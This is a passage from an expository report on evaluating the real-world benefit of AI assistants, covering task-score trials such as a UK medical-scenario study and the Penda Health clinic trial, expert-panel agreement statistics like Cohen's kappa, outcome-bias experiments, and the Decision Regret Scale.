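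Counts of output need a similar discount. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa supposes that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and that AI sped up nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, research output would then be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long to do the same thing, the real amount of code merged is only about 4.4 times as high, and Kwa's estimates of the gain in research fall to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, so the gain is probably large even after these corrections.

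### Medical scenarios with an answer key

Researchers can avoid substitution by giving everyone the same problem, one that has an agreed answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

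Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants got credit for choosing the agreed course of action and for naming at least one condition on the list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses in each group.

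They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one when talking with a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants given a model did far worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants given a model (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

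The transcripts help explain this. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant often did not include it in the final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only 34 percent of these were on the doctors' list, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the ones that were. When two people described a brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

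Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients. These did better than real people, and their scores barely predicted how real people would do. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers were closer to real ones, but choosing among three products to meet a known requirement is much easier to simulate than deciding which symptoms to mention.

GPT-4o did not make people's answers more accurate, but those who used it were more likely than the control group to say afterwards that they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions. The other two models had no such effect. A researcher who used recommendations to measure benefit would have concluded that GPT-4o helped.

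The study's participants were not ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Newer models are much more capable, but Bean and colleagues warn that better scores for a model alone may not lead to better results for people using it. The scoring rule for conditions did not penalize wrong guesses, so participants could improve their scores by listing more conditions. Because a single accuracy figure does not show which mistakes are dangerous, the researchers reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately, and all the groups tended to underestimate it. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study from 2026, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended care within a day or two in over half of the emergency cases, when the patient needed help immediately.

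### Where a task score works and where it misleads

Task success is the best measure when people agree on the goal, someone can check the result, and the result comes quickly. One example is finding the right medical service for a set of symptoms. Such a trial can take weeks instead of years. The largest expense is often people's time. METR's first trial was costly for a study of only 16 developers because it paid them $150 an hour. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25.

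A task score can mislead when important faults are hard to see. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents often got the main function of a change right but left out documentation or important tests. A researcher who checked only whether the program worked would have missed these omissions. In METR's first trial, another developer usually reviewed each change, and the measured time included corrections. Few companies measure productivity this strictly. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so part of the time programmers saved became work for their reviewers.

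AI assistance can also cause problems that appear after the experiment ends. Code that passes review may be hard to maintain later, and the person maintaining it may not be the one who saved time by using AI. Researchers could test for this by asking other programmers to modify the code months later, without telling them which parts AI helped write.

A more basic mistake is to score the wrong goal. Suppose the woman with the job offer asks an assistant to help her negotiate. The assistant might well help her get a higher salary, and a trial could measure the increase to the dollar within a week. But the trial would record the same success whether or not she should have taken the job.

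## Expert panels that judge decisions and advice

Whether a woman should have taken a job on an AI's advice is a matter of judgment, so researchers might ask experts who have advised many people in her position. The experts can answer within weeks, without waiting to see how her life turns out, and they may notice things she would miss, such as a bad clause in the contract. Sound decisions should lead to better results on average, but because the experts judge the decision rather than its results, their approval is only a prediction of benefit.

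### How a panel works

Suppose 400 people with job offers take part in a trial, and half of them have the assistant. A panel could judge their decisions in six steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of decisions from both groups, so that nobody can pick the ones that flatter the assistant.
2. They remove anything that gives away a person's group, such as a remark about what the chatbot said. They also hide how things turned out, because knowing the result can distort a judge's view of the decision.
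3. They write a rubric, a list of criteria that explains what earns each score. One criterion might be whether the person compared the cost of living in the two cities.
4. Two or more experts rate the same cases without consulting each other.
5. Where the experts disagree, the researchers apply a rule they chose beforehand. They might average the scores, take the majority view or let a senior expert decide.
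6. The researchers report how often the experts agreed before anyone settled the disputes.

Raw agreement can make a panel look better than it is. Two experts who approve of nearly everything will usually agree, even if they never read the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave as many approvals as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

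For example, suppose two career advisers judge 100 decisions. Both call 50 of them sound and 20 unsound. Only the first calls another 10 sound, and only the second calls the remaining 20 sound. They agree on 70 decisions, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.70. The first calls 60 decisions sound and the second 70, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which puts their agreement about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

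Kappa can also make a panel look worse than it is when nearly all the answers are the same. If two advisers each reject four decisions out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 92 and kappa is about −0.04. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this the "kappa paradox". Its two physicians agreed on 92 to 95 percent of queries, with kappas between 0.00 and 0.18. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether points raised by human reviewers of research papers were correct. They agreed 84.7 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.12, but Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81. Researchers should report raw agreement and the frequency of each answer alongside kappa. A low kappa in such cases still means the panel has not shown that it can reliably spot the rare bad decision.

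Several related statistics use the same scale, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings, and the intraclass correlation suits numerical scores.

### How often experts agree about AI's work

In HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians marked whether an AI's answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. It also cites HealthBench's own analysis, which used a different calculation and put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75 percent.

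Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation in their verdicts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation and the criterion for 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. They disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4 percent of cases in which the information was adequate but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. Giving experts more background should therefore help, though missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from experts judging the same case differently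 at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline type, repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, had experts in 44 occupations compare unlabeled pieces of work by AI models and human professionals. A grader's score H was 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was the average of

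1 − |H₁ − H₂|

and came to 71 percent. Graders who tossed coins and never declared a tie would have reached 50 percent. When other experts looked again at work by GPT-5 that had lost, about 23 percent of their ratings said that GPT-5's version was actually better.

Agreement between experts varied widely in three papers from 2026. Four experts who graded AI-written operational plans in *MA-Bench* (2026) had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 and split two against two on 26 of 190 items. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored AI tools for medical research without first studying shared examples. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.30 and differed by 13.8 points on average. Two experts in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) agreed much more closely when applying written standards to information sources, although neither had helped write the standards. Krippendorff's alpha was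 0.83 for one standard and 0.69 for the other.

These tasks are too different to show that the written standards made the difference, but judging without a shared rubric is clearly risky. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes graders with different rubrics whose scores for the same case ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Disagreement can also be larger than the effect a study is trying to detect. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), the two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, while the improvement under study was 0.39 points. Random disagreement of that size averages out over hundreds of cases, but not over a handful.

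### The 2025 study at Penda Health

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The clinics are staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they made all the decisions. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

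Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the tool. The study covered 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without, and a reported 39,849 patient visits, although the figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. It ran from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The main results cover the period from March 1, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool and Penda had begun to coach them in using it. (A separate randomized trial at Penda followed in 2026.)

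Penda randomized 106 clinicians rather than patients, which made chance differences between the groups more likely. Korom and colleagues adjusted for this and found similar reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors. Clinicians without the tool may also have picked up better habits from colleagues who had it, which would make the measured effect too small.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing about the tool or the study. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Beforehand, they had training and saw an agreed example of every score. Two AI models later rated the visits using the same instructions. All three sets of ratings favored the group with the tool:

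| Part of the visit | Fewer errors, rated by physicians (95% interval) | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Rated by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5% | 19.1% |

By the physicians' ratings, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

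Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their scores were within one point of each other 66 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the part of the visit. Despite the training, agreement on whether there had been any error was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.29.

Agreement this low does not by itself undermine the result, because random mistakes by raters usually make a difference look smaller. Suppose clinicians make errors in 40 percent of visits without a tool and 30 percent with it. If raters catch 80 percent of the errors but also wrongly flag 20 percent of the sound visits, they will report error rates of 44 and 38 percent, which shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 6. But this reasoning requires raters to make the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, and there is reason to doubt that they did.

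### Better notes or better care?

The reviewing physicians saw only the written record, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other. A reviewer can't tell from the record whether a clinician failed to ask a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. The largest reduction was in history-taking and examination errors, where fuller notes would help most.

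The AI raters found larger reductions than the physicians did in most categories. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians with the tool had spent weeks writing notes that satisfied one AI model, and similar models then graded those notes.

Better notes probably don't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions in the group with the tool, and more detailed notes would not correct a wrong prescription. But there is little direct evidence that patients recovered better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3 percent in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 percent of patients did not respond to the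 follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size.

Researchers can address this weakness by observing some of the care directly. They could record a random sample of visits with the patients' consent, or send in actors with scripted symptoms, and compare what the clinician did with what the notes say. If the tool improves the notes much more than the observed care, the difference estimates assistant influence. The sample can be fairly small, but it must include both groups.

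### Fluent advice and the Reddit comparison

When experts read the assistant's own words, its style can sway them. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters were recruited online, worked in jobs such as teaching, therapy, fitness training and human resources, and did not know where the answers came from. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they "may not technically be".

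The raters scored each answer on qualities such as clarity and likely effectiveness, then ranked the four answers. They ranked both AI answers clearly above both human comments. The gap widened when raters imagined the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality.

In a second study, 49 more raters judged revised answers to 25 of the requests, bringing the total to 210 raters. An AI model working alone expanded the top-voted human comments from an average of 113 words to 317, and these versions ranked best overall. Revisions that followed suggestions from the first study's raters and kept the human comments to about 120 words ranked last. These results can't show whether raters were rewarding length and polish or whether the longer versions contained better advice. When the question was about long-term benefit,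 the AI-revised versions of GPT-4o's answers ranked first.

Nobody in either study followed the advice, so the results show only how good it seemed, and any rating of its long-term benefit was a guess.

Style can also reveal which answers came from an AI, even without labels. Raters in the first study flagged the AI answers as AI-written far more often than the human ones. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their graders might have recognized OpenAI's models by their dashes, Claude by its use of the first person, and Grok because it sometimes named itself. In their study, telling GPT-5 to check its work for layout problems and errors also raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect better accuracy, but formatting had caused many of GPT-5's losses.

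To control for style, researchers can have an editor rewrite all the answers in the same format and at a similar length, or show experts only a list of the recommended actions. Both methods can remove part of the benefit, since a clear, kind answer may do more good by making people more likely to act on it. It's best to have separate experts rate the original and plain versions, which shows how much of the assistant's advantage depends on presentation.

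### The user's aims and the expert's time

Experts can misjudge realized benefit because they apply the standards of their profession instead of those of the people affected. For example, a career adviser may approve of a woman's move because it pays well and leads to promotion, when she most wanted to stay near her partner.

Those standards sometimes serve people better than their own first impressions. In a follow-up analysis of the Penda data, 7.9 percent of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those whose medication was appropriate. Patients seem to have been more content when they got the drugs they wanted, whether or not they needed them. The experts' standards help here because physicians know more about antibiotics than patients do. A career adviser has no such advantage over the woman in judging how much her relationship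 matters to her.

Researchers can deal with this by asking people about their goals before they use the assistant, since the assistant may change what they say they want. One person might write that she wants a higher salary but will not live apart from her partner for more than six months. The researchers give these answers to the experts, who judge how well each decision served the person's goals. The extra context might also make experts agree more often, because missing information was a large source of disagreement among the physicians in HealthBench.

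Expert time is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. When experts graded a task for the first time, they needed 109 minutes, worth $86 at typical wages. The study collected nine gradings per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, those gradings would take one person close to a full working year, unless graders rank several models at once.

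A limited budget usually goes further if most cases get only one rating. Let σ_c² be the true variance in quality between cases, σ_r² the variance that raters add, N the total number of ratings and k the number of ratings per case. The variance of the estimated average is then

(k × σ_c² + σ_r²) / N

which is smallest when k = 1. The formula assumes that extra cases cost nothing apart from the rating time, as with existing medical files. Researchers still need two ratings on some cases to measure agreement. The Penda study got second ratings for about a quarter of its sample.

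AI graders are much cheaper, but they can favor the same kinds of answers as the assistant. The automated grader in GDPval agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, only 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. It agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's own more capable models, which may reflect a tendency of AI models to favor their own answers. A safer arrangement is to have an AI grade everything, have experts grade a random sample from both groups, and check whether the AI's errors favor one group.

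### Scoring advice against an explicit model

For some decisions, a written theory can replace the panel. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, compared an assistant's advice with a life cycle model, which economists use to work out how people should save and invest as they age. Each year a person chooses how much to spend and how to invest the rest, without knowing future pay, job losses or market returns. Leaving aside the risk of death, the best plan maximizes the expected value of

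Σ βᵗ × cₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where cₜ is spending in year t. The number β is how much satisfaction next year counts relative to satisfaction this year, and γ is how strongly the person dislikes risk.

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial advice and kept 952 responses. They simulated 1,000 lives from age 22. At each age, they took a request from someone in similar circumstances, inserted the simulated person's finances and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second AI model turned the advice into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's random changes in pay, employment and investment returns.

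Following the advice would have moved most people closer to the theory's broad principles. Nearly everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. The simulated people also put most of their risky investments into diversified stock funds and held a smaller share in stocks after about age 45.

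The advice did worse on finer points. People who lost their jobs were told to cut their spending by about half, roughly as much as their income had fallen, even when they had enough savings to cut less. The best-fitting value of β was 1.034, which would mean caring more about next year than this year. When the researchers wrote a fuller request themselves, β fell to a more ordinary 0.990. An expert reading a single answer could easily miss this pattern.

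An explicit model applies the same standard every time. Because the simulation covers many possible futures, a lucky year on the stock market can't make bad advice look good. Fluent writing doesn't directly affect the equations, though it might affect the AI model that turns the advice into numbers.

The main weakness of the score is that it depends on the theory being right. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that advice to save "too much" may be sensible if people tend to save less than they are told to. The model also leaves out housing and insurance decisions, and it does not determine how advice should differ between people. The assistant recommended more stocks when a request was labeled as a man's than when the same request was labeled as a woman's. This could be bias, or a reasonable response to differences in life expectancy and income risk. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly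 good*, Choukhmane says in an interview with Vereckey that there are no clear benchmarks for AI financial advice.

The simulated people also followed the assistant's advice exactly, every year of their lives. The study therefore measures the effect of following the advice, which could be much larger than the effect of receiving it.

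## Experiments on outcome bias: how knowing the result distorts judgment

Hiding results from an expert panel matters because people tend to rate the same decision higher when it ends well than when it ends badly, even though its maker could not have foreseen the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. It affects any measure that asks people to look back on an assistant's advice, since they usually know what happened next.

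### What the decision maker knew and what the judge knows

A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain from a heart condition. He can expect to live to 65. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. If those who survive it live to 70 on average, surgery offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. A physician's decision to operate is therefore reasonable, even if the man dies during surgery.

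Baron and Hershey (1988) used this case in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They divide the relevant information into three kinds:

- **Actor information** is what only the decision maker knows when deciding, such as how frail the patient looked.
- **Judge information** is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, which often includes the result.
- **Joint information** is what both know, such as the 8 percent risk.

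Researchers can test for outcome bias by telling people everything the decision maker knew and varying only the result. The result then can't tell people anything more about how good the decision was, so any difference in their ratings of the decision is a mistake.

### The 1988 experiments and later replications

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They were instructed to judge the quality of the thinking behind each decision. On average, they rated a physician's decision to perform a heart operation 0.85 when it succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The true effect was probably larger, because every student saw both versions of each case, and many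 said they remembered and repeated their earlier rating.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no but still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet their ratings favored successes by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The students may have suspected that the physicians knew something the descriptions left out. To rule this out, another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the $200 instead. People rated that choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

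The bias also affected whom people were willing to trust. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between decks of cards, where a red card would win $20 for both the student and the classmate. In one version, the classmate drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colors, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. A black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, so switching makes sense after drawing black but not after drawing red. The classmate who lost therefore chose better than the one who won. Yet of the 29 students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

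One possible explanation is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey found some evidence for this, but not enough to explain the whole effect.

A sample of 20 students is very small, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one version. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a standardized effect size of 1.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.26). When the patient decided, the effect size was 0.77.

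However, most of these participants, unlike the original students, thought they should take the result into account. Among the 44 who thought they should not, the effect was 0.64, with a wide interval of 0.21 to 1.08. This smaller figure better estimates how much results sway people who are trying to ignore them, because the larger ones also reflect a sincere belief that results show how good a decision was.

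*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included a stricter version of the heart case. The risk of death was 8 percent in the scenario where the operation succeeded and 2 percent in the one where the patient died, so the decision that ended badly was the safer one. People still rated it lower, at 0.88 compared with 1.66, and the gap was similar in a later wave of the survey.

### Hindsight bias and expert reviewers

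Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, in which people who know a result overstate how predictable it was. In experiments published in 1975 and cited by Baron and Hershey, Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a situation had ended and asked them what probability people who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

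Suppose the woman who took the job in another city is laid off after three months. A reviewer with hindsight bias will think that the company's troubles were obvious from the start. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept that the risk of a layoff was only 5 percent and still rate the advice lower because she lost the job. Giving reviewers the odds helps reduce hindsight bias, but Baron and Hershey's participants knew the odds and still showed outcome bias. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the exact odds, so both biases can affect the same judgment.

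Professional experience does not prevent outcome bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practicing anesthesiologists 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

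In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. Part of the difference may be reasonable inference, because a reviewer who reads only a summary could suspect that a permanent injury followed a mistake the summary left out. The reviewers also relied on their own sense of good practice instead of written criteria. Such criteria might have reduced the effect, but the study did not test this.

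In a trial of an AI assistant, a panel that knows the results therefore can't provide an independent check on them. If people with the assistant happen to have better luck, the panel will tend to rate their decisions more highly. The ratings and the results will then agree partly because the panel saw the results.

### How results change reliance on an algorithm

People also use results to decide whether to keep following an adviser. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, with an algorithm recommending each move. Always following the algorithm would have raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8 to 35.2 percent.

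Players who followed the algorithm's recommendation rejected its next one 21.1 percent of the time after a win, 28.1 percent after a draw, and 33.4 percent after a loss. They were more forgiving of their own judgment, since those who had rejected the advice were just as likely to reject it again after a draw as after a win. When the algorithm contradicted their first choice, players overruled it about half the time, and on average they did hardly better than their unaided opponents. A researcher who used reliance on the algorithm to measure its value would partly have been measuring each player's recent luck.

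Trust can recover after one bad result. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked 87 people to forecast river levels over ten rounds. Everyone received the same advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong and the other nine were good. After the early mistake, reliance on the algorithm did not drop more than reliance on the expert, and it then grew more than reliance on the expert did.

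Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, had 212 people imagine purchases and investments that turned out badly. Participants were much more willing to use an adviser again if they had rejected advice that proved right than if they had followed advice that proved wrong. The study can't separate the effect of the advice's accuracy from the effect of following it, and the losses were hypothetical. It did not find that people judged wrong advice from an AI more harshly than wrong advice from a human.

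People who don't learn the results may not notice that an adviser is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned it. In one experiment, the model was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the last question, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about.

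| | Gave in to a model that had been right four times | Gave in to a model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Learning the correct answers helped students resist the model that had been wrong. But a model's good record made students easier to mislead, because they relied on the model even when they had good reason to trust their own answer. These questions had definite answers, which the students learned at once. But as Jones and colleagues point out, the results of financial or career advice often come late and depend on many other things.

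### When results are good evidence

Hiding the results from anyone may seem perverse, since people ask for advice because they want things to go well, and realized benefit is defined by how things turn out.

A study of realized benefit should count results. Outcome bias is a mistake in a separate task, judging how good a particular decision or piece of advice was. If the heart patient dies, his death should count in any measure of what surgery does for patients, but it does not show that his physician chose badly.

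Baron and Hershey also describe two situations in which results are legitimate evidence about a decision maker. One is when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. After a space shuttle accident, for example, it is reasonable to suspect that someone made a bad decision and to investigate. Users of AI assistants are often in this position, because they may not know what information an answer rests on or how uncertain it is. A bad result is then a reason to examine the advice more closely, but it doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

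The other is when there are many similar decisions. Drawing one card from an unfamiliar deck reveals little about its mix of colors, but drawing hundreds reveals a lot. Suppose one assistant's advice leads to success in 60 percent of cases and another's in 55 percent. A standard formula gives the number of cases that a study needs for each assistant:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

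The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 percent. The required number falls quickly as the gap widens, to about 385 cases each for success rates of 60 and 50 percent.

A single success is almost no evidence of which assistant someone is using. It is 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09, times as likely with the better assistant as with the worse one. Someone who started with no idea which one she had should now be about 52 percent sure that she has the better one. Even ten successes in a row would favor the better assistant by only about 2.4 to 1. In the rock-paper-scissors game, a win was 35.2/30.8, or about 1.14, times as likely for a player who always followed the algorithm, so one round was similarly weak evidence that its advice helped.

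The woman with the job offer will face only a few such decisions in her life, so she can't judge an assistant by her own results. A developer with thousands of users could judge it by their results if it followed up on what happened to them. The calculation also assumes that both assistants handle equally difficult cases, which random assignment makes likely.

### Keeping the result out of the judgment

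The simplest remedy is to collect judgments before anyone knows the result. Even the woman can do this by recording, before she starts the job, how sound she thinks her decision is.

Hiding a known result from raters takes care, because documents written later may reveal it. For example, a letter that mentions a "former employer" shows that the job has ended. To estimate how much such clues affect ratings, researchers could borrow Caplan and colleagues' method by attaching invented good and bad outcomes to a small sample of cases and measuring how much the ratings change.

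The result can't be hidden from the woman herself, which is one reason to interpret later regret cautiously. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the decision maker's point of view at the time. A note she wrote when deciding, with her reasons and the risks she saw, would make this easier. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to decision makers' intentions reduced outcome bias. Simply warning the woman about the bias is unlikely to be enough, since most of the students Baron and Hershey questioned already agreed that results should not count.

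When there are enough cases, researchers can instead average the results in each group, which reduces the effect of luck without requiring anyone to judge the decisions. With only a few dozen cases, the average still depends heavily on luck, and ratings from experts who don't know the results are usually a better guide to the quality of the advice.

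## Users' later reports: regret and retrospective satisfaction

The easiest way to learn how a decision turned out is to ask the person who made it for a retrospective report, meaning her own later account of regret, satisfaction or benefit. She knows things about her life that no expert or tax record will show. But she has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### What regret compares

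In their study of AI and human advisers, Stachowicz and Idzikowska distinguish regret from disappointment. A person feels regret when she compares her result with the one she imagines a different choice would have brought, and disappointment when she compares it with what the same choice would have brought in better circumstances. Suppose the woman who moved for a job is laid off. She feels regret if she thinks she should have stayed where she was, and disappointment if she thinks everything would have been fine had the company kept its largest client.

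Regret and realized benefit both compare an actual result with an alternative. But regret compares one choice with another, while realized benefit compares life with the assistant to life without it. A user may regret taking a job the assistant recommended even if she would have taken it without any advice, in which case the assistant made no difference. Comparing average regret between groups randomly assigned to have the assistant or not deals with this problem.

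Randomization does not make the imagined alternative more accurate. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of fertility decisions by women with cancer, notes that people tend to think about how the past could have been better rather than worse. A woman who left her job, for example, may picture it without the manager she disliked.

### The Decision Regret Scale

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, tested a questionnaire of five statements on four groups of patients who had made different health care decisions. Respondents think of one decision and rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers subtract 1 from each rating and multiply by 25. For the second and fourth statements, where agreement means more regret, they then subtract the result from 100. The average of the five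 numbers is the regret score, which runs from 0 (no regret) to 100.

Here is how the woman might answer about her move, with the statements paraphrased:

| Statement | Her answer | (Answer − 1) × 25 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was right | 2 (agree) | 25 | 25 |
| She regrets the choice | 4 (disagree) | 75 | 100 − 75 = 25 |
| She would choose the same again | 3 (neither) | 50 | 50 |
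| The choice did her a lot of harm | 5 (strongly disagree) | 100 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| The decision was wise | 2 (agree) | 25 | 25 |

Her score is (25 + 25 + 50 + 0 + 25)/5 = 25. The scoring instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* leave out both the reversal and the averaging, so anyone who followed them literally would give a person with no regret a score of 200.

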